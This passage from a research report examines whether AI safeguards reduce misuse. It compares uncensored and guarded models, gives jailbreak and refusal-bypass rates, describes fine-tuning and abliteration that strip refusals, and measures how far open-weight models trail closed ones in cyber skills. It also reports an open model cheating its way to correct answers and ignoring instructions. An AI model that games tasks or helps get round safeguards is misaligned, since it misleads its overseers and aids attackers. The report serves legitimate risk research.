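The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified ones. For harmful instructions such as fraud scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 per cent. It rose least for prompts that invited biased or stereotyped answers. Model size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

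GPT-5 classified the responses as compliant or non-compliant. Sokhansanj checked its work by classifying 300 responses by hand, and agreed with it on 99.7 per cent of them. The classifications are therefore probably reliable, at least by his standard of what counts as compliance.

The meaning of the counts is less certain. Some prompts were classed as unsafe because they conflict with Chinese rules on social stability, and answering those may harm nobody. Partial compliance counted as compliance, and nobody graded whether the answers would have worked. The 20 modified models were not all made from the five unmodified ones, so part of the gap between the groups could come from differences between model families. Compliance also varied a good deal among the unmodified models. One from DeepSeek complied with 39 per cent of requests, and none of the other four complied with more than 18 per cent.

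None of this is likely to account for a gap of 61 percentage points, especially since the Llama comparison shows a difference in the same direction. But the modified models still declined or failed to answer a fifth of the requests, so a model labelled "uncensored" may keep some of its refusals.

### Differences among guarded services

Commercial chatbots differ from one another almost as much as modified models differ from unmodified ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users who hinted that they were planning violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the testers used accounts for two supposed 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses to scenarios that included school shootings and knife attacks.

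Perplexity gave assistance in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses. With roughly 70 responses per chatbot, the difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two responses, too small to be meaningful, but the difference between those two and Claude is far too large to be chance.

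*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread among ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of the attacks and a small Mistral model to 96 per cent. Across all ten, direct requests succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time and one type of jailbreak 86.0 per cent. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

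In its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate argues from its results that the necessary safeguards already exist and that companies choose not to use them. The differences between chatbots support the first claim, because if one popular chatbot can refuse most of these requests, others could too. However, the test did not measure how many harmless questions the stricter chatbots also refuse.

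Differences in the strength of safeguards across services offer a second natural experiment on whether safeguards prevent misuse. Researchers could compare services with strong safeguards to services with weak ones, instead of comparing guarded models to unguarded ones. If safeguards reduce harm, services with weak safeguards should be involved in more harmful acts per malicious user.

This comparison avoids some of the difficulties with open-weight models. Neither kind of service requires technical skill to use, and the providers of both can keep logs that might later tie an account to a crime. Services also have many different levels of protection, so researchers could check whether harm rises steadily as safeguards weaken.

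Comparing misuse across AI services with stronger and weaker safeguards can mislead. A provider that invests in strong refusals probably also looks harder for abuse and publishes more of what it finds, which would make its service look more dangerous than a careless competitor's. The services also attract different users, and their models differ in ability. Users moving from one service to another would further distort the comparison. A better design would follow one service before and after it tightened its safeguards, while checking the other services for signs that its users had moved to them.

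Even the services with the strongest safeguards in these tests are less secure than their refusal rates suggest. The US Government Accountability Office's investigators needed less than half a day to get their attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Half a day is a very short delay in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, though a provider might later have banned a real attacker.

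Service-side safeguards are generally harder to isolate than refusal training. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Moonshot's own service with its filter on and on an outside host with no filter. The comparison is close to ideal because both settings used the same published model. However, the model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first setting and off in the second, so a difference in the answers could come from either the filter or the reasoning.

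### What removal costs in ability

Attackers would gain little from removing a model's safeguards if doing so also made the model much less capable. Sokhansanj found that 0.6 per cent of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6 per cent were nonsense, compared with no errors from the unmodified models. He infers that attackers do not have to give up capability to get compliance. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because a model can lose some skill and still write fluent sentences.

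Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the model to stop refusing requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and that the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The researchers then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed a worst case in which the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description.

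In biology, the clearest change came on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above 20 per cent, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. Part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing, and part from improved ability.

The trained model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a closer stand-in for practical work. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

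The released model refused none of the cybersecurity test tasks, so removing its refusals did not help an attacker. Extra training barely helped either, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Refusals had limited the model's help with biology, but in cybersecurity the limit was its own ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a later and more capable open-weight model, did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits.

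OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that even the trained versions did not reach "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

This judgement deserves some care, because OpenAI wanted to release the model and most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI also did not give competing open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what a hostile user could get from them and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. But the finding applies to one model from 2025, and the researchers warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

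### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is meant to give even downloaded copies some protection against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design but different training data, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available.

The researchers' filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of words connected with biological threats. The strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

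The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that a model could not answer by comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The models still resisted this fine-tuning, whereas earlier protections, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

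The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. Another type of safeguard made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the documents can read them without a model's help. That is a fair answer for a small model that only looks up facts, but it is less reassuring for a model that can reason well about what it reads.

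OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss and compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the two did about equally well on biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing. This hardly contradicts the earlier result, because half a large dataset may still contain everything a model needs to learn, and gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways.

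Work in 2026 has been more encouraging about scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the harmless text. The method worked better as models grew. In the largest model they trained, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed learning of the removed subject about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in the computing power spent on it. That model is still far smaller than the ones that worry governments.

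The protection filtering gives also depends on how hard the attacker tries. *DETER* (2026), a November study of another way to suppress knowledge during training, cites earlier work in which stronger fine-tuning made safeguards much less durable than their developers had reported. Its researchers therefore tuned the attack before measuring how much retraining a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. This measures protection by the effort an attack takes, which is more realistic than asking whether a safeguard can be broken at all. Whether filtering caused the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured is also disputed.

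If a leading developer published a well-filtered open-weight model, the model would lack some dangerous knowledge, but no provider would be monitoring its users. This combination is unusual, so misuse of the model could help show how much misuse depends on what a model knows and how much on whether anyone monitors its use.

### From answers to harm

In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified models answered about a quarter as many requests as the modified ones, so for a single request, refusal training blocked roughly 76 per cent of what an uncensored model would have answered (1 − 19.2/80). That figure should not be used in the earlier formula as the share of attempts that safeguards block, because an attacker who is refused can ask again.

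Suppose each rewording of a request had the same independent chance of success as the first. An unmodified model would then have a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.808³) of complying at least once in three tries, and an 88 per cent chance in ten. A modified model would almost certainly have complied by the third try. The gap between them would shrink from 61 percentage points on the first request to about 12 after ten. In practice, a model that declines one version of a request is likely to decline the next, so the gap would close more slowly. An attack may also need hundreds of answers, and a provider may notice someone who keeps asking.

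The tests also end once the model has answered. None of the testers tried to defraud anyone or make a weapon, and a detailed plan may be wrong or may leave out the step at which most people fail. The testers also didn't have to decide whether to give up, lie about their purpose or download another model after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 real cases in which AI assisted with terrorism or mass violence, but its list has no matching count of people who did nothing after a model refused them. The laboratory tests are strong evidence that safeguards change what models answer. Whether safeguards also change the amount of harm depends on what people do after a model answers or refuses.

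## Measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Capability lag is the main confounder in any comparison of open-weight and closed models, because a low number of attacks made with open-weight models may mean only that those models were too weak to help. Researchers can measure it more easily than most confounders because they can test the models without having to find the people misusing them.

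### How researchers date a model

The usual method is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026, scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

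These counts include only closed models that the public could use. A company may have reached the same score earlier with a private model, but criminals outside the company couldn't have used it.

A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on an index where the leading closed model scored 60. Nobody could yet say how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60. The method measures a lag only after an open-weight model has matched a closed one, so a sudden advance by closed models doesn't lengthen the measured lag until an open-weight model catches up.

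The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, used 17 sets of tests and measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The team suspects that some developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, or at least fail to filter them out. Part of the difference may also arise because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

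### The British study of cyber skills

A general index is a poor guide to any particular kind of misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in cybersecurity for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It published the results in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 called for roughly one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months.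 DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, a lag of five months.

In the second test, each model tried to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 had, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading model even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimates overall.

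For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a competent criminal could do the planning and use the model for the separate tasks, where the lag was shorter.

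Safeguards barely impeded AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. An uncensored copy may therefore be little more useful for cyberattacks than the original. OpenAI's earlier cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss also suggested this. A study of cybercrime should thus compare guarded closed services with all kinds of open-weight models, including unaltered ones.

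The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. But at the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus. The extra attempts would partly make up for using a weaker model, unless the failed ones alerted the victim.

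### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and dated its cyber skills to the same month as AISI's narrow tasks did. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be

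p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting these numbers to many models' results on many tasks puts all the models on one scale. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and close to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2's lag therefore ranges from about three months to nearly seven, depending on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it equalled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
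| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The individual scores help explain the spread. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model when it was released in April, scored 99.5. These problems were too easy to separate strong models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

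Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the leading US models did so in 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into a lag in months.

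They ran the US models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. That is the right way to measure ability, but it overstates what most criminals could get from the public versions, which have the safeguards on. For criminals choosing between Kimi K3 and a public closed service, the gap might therefore be much smaller than the one between step 17 and step 28.5. Kimi K3 could even be more useful to them if the filters work well.

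Closed models' safeguards may also have slowed the development of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If this is right, a closed model's filters also limit what models distilled from it learn. But the explanation rests on an unproven allegation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills.

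### Estimates beyond cybersecurity

The research group Epoch AI has published several estimates of the lag, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. Its general index showed an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. On a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

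For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of 6 to 7 months in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. The lag looks longer than AISI's 4 to 7 months partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, whereas AISI counted from each model's release.

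It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking overall. AISI's figures show it narrowing in cybersecurity, but *How far behind are open models* found that the lag across many subjects was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. Frontier progress is also uneven. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make a similar advance.

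We don't know whether the lag in biology is the same as in cybersecurity, because there seems to be no comparable public measurement. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI checked only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so the result measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

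OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closest to measuring the lag. The version OpenAI trained to be dangerous roughly matched o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier, on some biology tests and scored lower on others. This suggests a lag of four months or somewhat more, but the estimate is based on one model from 2025, with OpenAI's own experts acting as the attacker.

Comparing open and closed models is harder still for specialised biological tools, such as those for designing proteins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Where the best tool of its kind is open, there is no lag to measure and no equivalent with safeguards to compare it with.

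### When equal scores don't mean equal usefulness

An open-weight model with the same score as a closed one may still be less useful to a criminal, most obviously because of the hardware needed to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a gaming graphics card holds. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on data-centre chips.

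Someone without the hardware to run the strongest open-weight models can use a smaller model, rent servers or pay a hosting company. A hosting company may keep logs and a rented server leaves a billing record, so the strongest models are hard to use in complete privacy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. The relevant lag for a criminal who wants privacy may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

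The software around a model also affects what it can do. To attack a network, a model needs a program that lets it run commands, read the results and keep track of its progress. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that tests should cover the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. Customers of closed services often get well-made agent software with the model, whereas someone with downloaded weights may have to assemble it. This advantage can disappear quickly if others share good software for open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

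Models with the same score on a single measure may differ in reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is one in ten, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough against a victim who doesn't notice the failures. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it makes unreliable models look more capable than they would be against a defended network.

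Tests of GLM-5.3 by the security firm Irregular showed the same pattern. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it sometimes cheated. A criminal may not mind cheating, but a model that ignores instructions could ruin an operation that depends on stealth. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar weakness in legitimate work. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

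Open-weight models could still cause harm in practice. In a controlled test, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Open-weight models can also become much more useful without a large change in their lag. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but the general point is sound. Whether a model can help with a crime depends on its absolute ability. An open-weight model could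 trail by a week and still be useless to a criminal if the closed models were useless too.

### Comparing models of equal ability

Researchers can use the lag estimates to choose which models to pair in a capability-matched comparison, which sets misuse of an open-weight model today against misuse of an equally capable closed model when that model was new. For a study of narrow cyber tasks, Opus 4.6 is the obvious match for GLM-5.2. Researchers could count the crimes in which people used Opus 4.6 from February to May 2026 and those in which people used GLM-5.2 from June to September, then divide each count by the estimated number of malicious users. For a study of long attacks on networks, AISI's results suggest using Opus 4.5 instead and starting the first period in November 2025.

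This design addresses the objection that open-weight models were too weak. If criminals did real damage with Opus 4.6 when it was new and almost none with GLM-5.2, a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the difference. If GLM-5.2 caused more damage per malicious user, its missing safeguards would be a plausible cause. Low counts for both would be weak evidence either way, unless other evidence showed that models at that level could help with the crime in question.

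The months between the two periods can distort the result. Suppose criminals become better at using AI, so that the harm done by the average malicious user grows by 10 per cent a month, whichever model they use. After a lag of four months, the open-weight model would appear 46 per cent more harmful than an equally capable closed model (1.1⁴ = 1.46), even if safeguards had no effect. After seven months it would appear 95 per cent more harmful. Falling prices would also make the open-weight model appear more harmful, and so would the price difference between the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro might attract more crime than Opus 4.5 because it costs less than a fortieth as much per task.

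Better defences have the opposite effect, and they changed fast in 2026. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious software flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Many of these organisations had been using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws with it. An open-weight model released after this work has fewer flaws to exploit, so the comparison could make missing safeguards look less important than they are.

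However, disclosing a vulnerability also shows attackers where to look, and many computers go unpatched for months. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes another wave of serious disclosures in October 2026, and reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. It isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders gained more from those months, so researchers can't correct for the change just by assuming defences improved.

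Some closed models also can't be matched with an open-weight model for comparing misuse. GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview in some cyber skills, but most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview when it was new, so there is no period of ordinary misuse of that model to compare.

The design doesn't remove self-selection either, since the first customers of an expensive closed model probably differ from people who seek out a cheap, unmonitored one. It also doesn't help with attribution.

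Comparing Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 over the same months would partly solve this problem. Opus 4.6 was still publicly available in July 2026, so researchers could count misuse of both models during that summer, when both faced the same defences. By then, though, people who knew how to get past Anthropic's safeguards had better closed models to use, and those who stayed with Opus 4.6 may have been unusual. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so a result that appeared in both would be more convincing than a result from only one.

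When the lag is short, open-weight models match closed ones more closely, but it is harder to tell which kind led to a change in misuse. If a wave of attacks began in August 2026, investigators would struggle to say whether it followed from the closed models of February or the open-weight model of June, because criminals need time to plan and police need time to investigate. The longer lags of 2025 would have made the effects easier to tell apart, but models were then poor at long attacks. By July 2026, only four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's simulated network attack, and Kimi K3 had just become the first open-weight model known to do so. For attacks that a model carries out largely by itself, open-weight models have been capable enough to make the comparison meaningful for only a few months.

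## Observations of who uses uncensored models, and for what

To calculate a misuse rate, researchers need to know how many people use a model, or how many malicious people do. The provider of a closed model can count its accounts, but nobody can count everyone who runs an uncensored model on a private computer, which may be offline. Researchers have instead counted things they can see, such as published models, downloads, software projects and servers left open to the internet. They have also read what criminals write about AI on their forums.

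### Counting models and copies

The most detailed count so far is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, a company that investigates threats involving AI. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms used to label uncensored models, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 repositories (pages where people post models and datasets), dated from January 2024 to early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to classify each one.

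| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Mergers of existing models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Irrelevant results | 5,367 |

No person checked GPT-5's classifications, so we don't know how many are wrong. The researchers also searched only one site for models, so they missed any that people share privately.

Most of the copies are uncensored models that someone has compressed to fit on an ordinary computer and reposted. Each original had 2.4 such copies on average, and three accounts made 52 per cent of them. One of those accounts had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, most of them not uncensored. A large number of copies can therefore reflect one person's automated process rather than wide demand.

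Producers posted about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025. In November 2025 a free tool that automates abliteration became popular, and over the next four and a half months producers posted an average of about 338 a month. By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. The other 46 per cent would be about 155 a month, so production by other methods seems to have grown too, although many models have no record of how they were made. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

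Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size, made up 41 per cent of the total. Because so many uncensored models are this small, a fourfold rise in their production does not mean that criminals can do four times as much with them.

To count uncensored models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 already labelled uncensored and traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. A model trained from an uncensored parent, or on data without refusals, is probably uncensored too. Software that learned from these links identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. The researchers tested 84 of these and judged all 84 uncensored.

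That total is close to the one from 10a Labs, but partly by coincidence. About three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, and their definition also included ordinary models whose developers had never added safeguards.

### Why downloads aren't users

The broad definition affects the download figures most. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models, or about 179 million in all. Ten models account for nearly half of these. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without moderation and that other developers use as a starting point for their own. Fewer than 8 per cent of the models had passed 10,000 downloads. The total mainly reflects the popularity of a few early open-weight models, and only a small part of it comes from models that someone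 altered to stop them refusing.

Even an accurate count of downloads could be far above or below the number of users. One person may download several sizes of the same model, and a company's servers may download it again each time they start. But a website can serve thousands of customers from a single download, and the count misses copies shared on memory sticks.

The number of repositories is an even worse measure of use. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. This tenfold growth in supply doesn't show that the number of users grew as much, since many of the new models may have had almost none.

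### What people build with them

Software projects show more clearly what uncensored models are used for, because developers usually describe the purpose of their software. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, cybersecurity tools 16 per cent and document-processing software another 16 per cent. The rest included coding tools and erotic role-play apps.

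The researchers classed 411 applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 1,232 (75 per cent) as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for lawful or harmful purposes. They reported no category for harmless software, so a program that summarises documents would count as ambiguous if it used an uncensored model. The 75 per cent therefore does not show how many applications were suspicious.

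Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications, 6 per cent. Two security professionals examined GitHub projects by hand and judged 14 of the 229 that used uncensored models to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. Most of the others were benign tools that people ran on their own machines. The gap between this figure and 10a Labs' 25 per cent may come from different definitions, the later date of 10a Labs' larger study, or its search terms. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for kinds of application, which may have turned up more projects that advertise hacking.

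The choice between these figures would greatly change a misuse rate. Suppose that uncensored models have a million users who cause 1,000 incidents, and that malicious people are as common among the users as malicious projects are among the applications. The higher figure would give 250,000 malicious users and 4 incidents per 1,000 of them, while the lower one would give 60,000 malicious users and about 17 incidents per 1,000. The assumption about how common malicious users are is doubtful, because a single hacking tool might have thousands of users or none. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of "likes") between them, or roughly seven each, so most are probably obscure.

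Developers started about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The number began to climb in the middle of 2025, months before the production of uncensored models jumped in November, which suggests that a shortage of models had not been holding developers back. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, a program for running models at home, which by then let people install an uncensored model with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use the Dolphin family of uncensored models, which is easy to get through Ollama.

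The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because open-weight models also became more capable during 2025, and 10a Labs did not check whether applications using ordinary models multiplied at the same rate. If people do use whichever version is easiest to install, a safeguard that an expert can remove in minutes may still stop many casual users.

### What hosting sites can do

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face does not screen for uncensored models in advance and acts only when users report them. About 17 per cent of the uncensored models they found were labelled as unsuitable for some audiences. WYSU notes that a hosting site could restrict access to models made specifically for harmful purposes.

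Removing the models from one site would not eliminate them. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified were also on at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs reports that one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but that copies of its models survive elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms removed abliterated models.

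10a Labs argues that action against the few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against the many producers. That is true at first, but when booter websites were seized, others quickly met the remaining demand. The more lasting effect might be on people who are merely curious, who might not look for an uncensored model on another site as a determined user would. A sudden ban by Hugging Face would also help researchers, who could check whether misuse fell after the date access became harder.

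### Servers left open to strangers

Security researchers have looked for models in use by scanning the internet for computers that run Ollama. The program normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports a 293-day scan by researchers from two security companies, which found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

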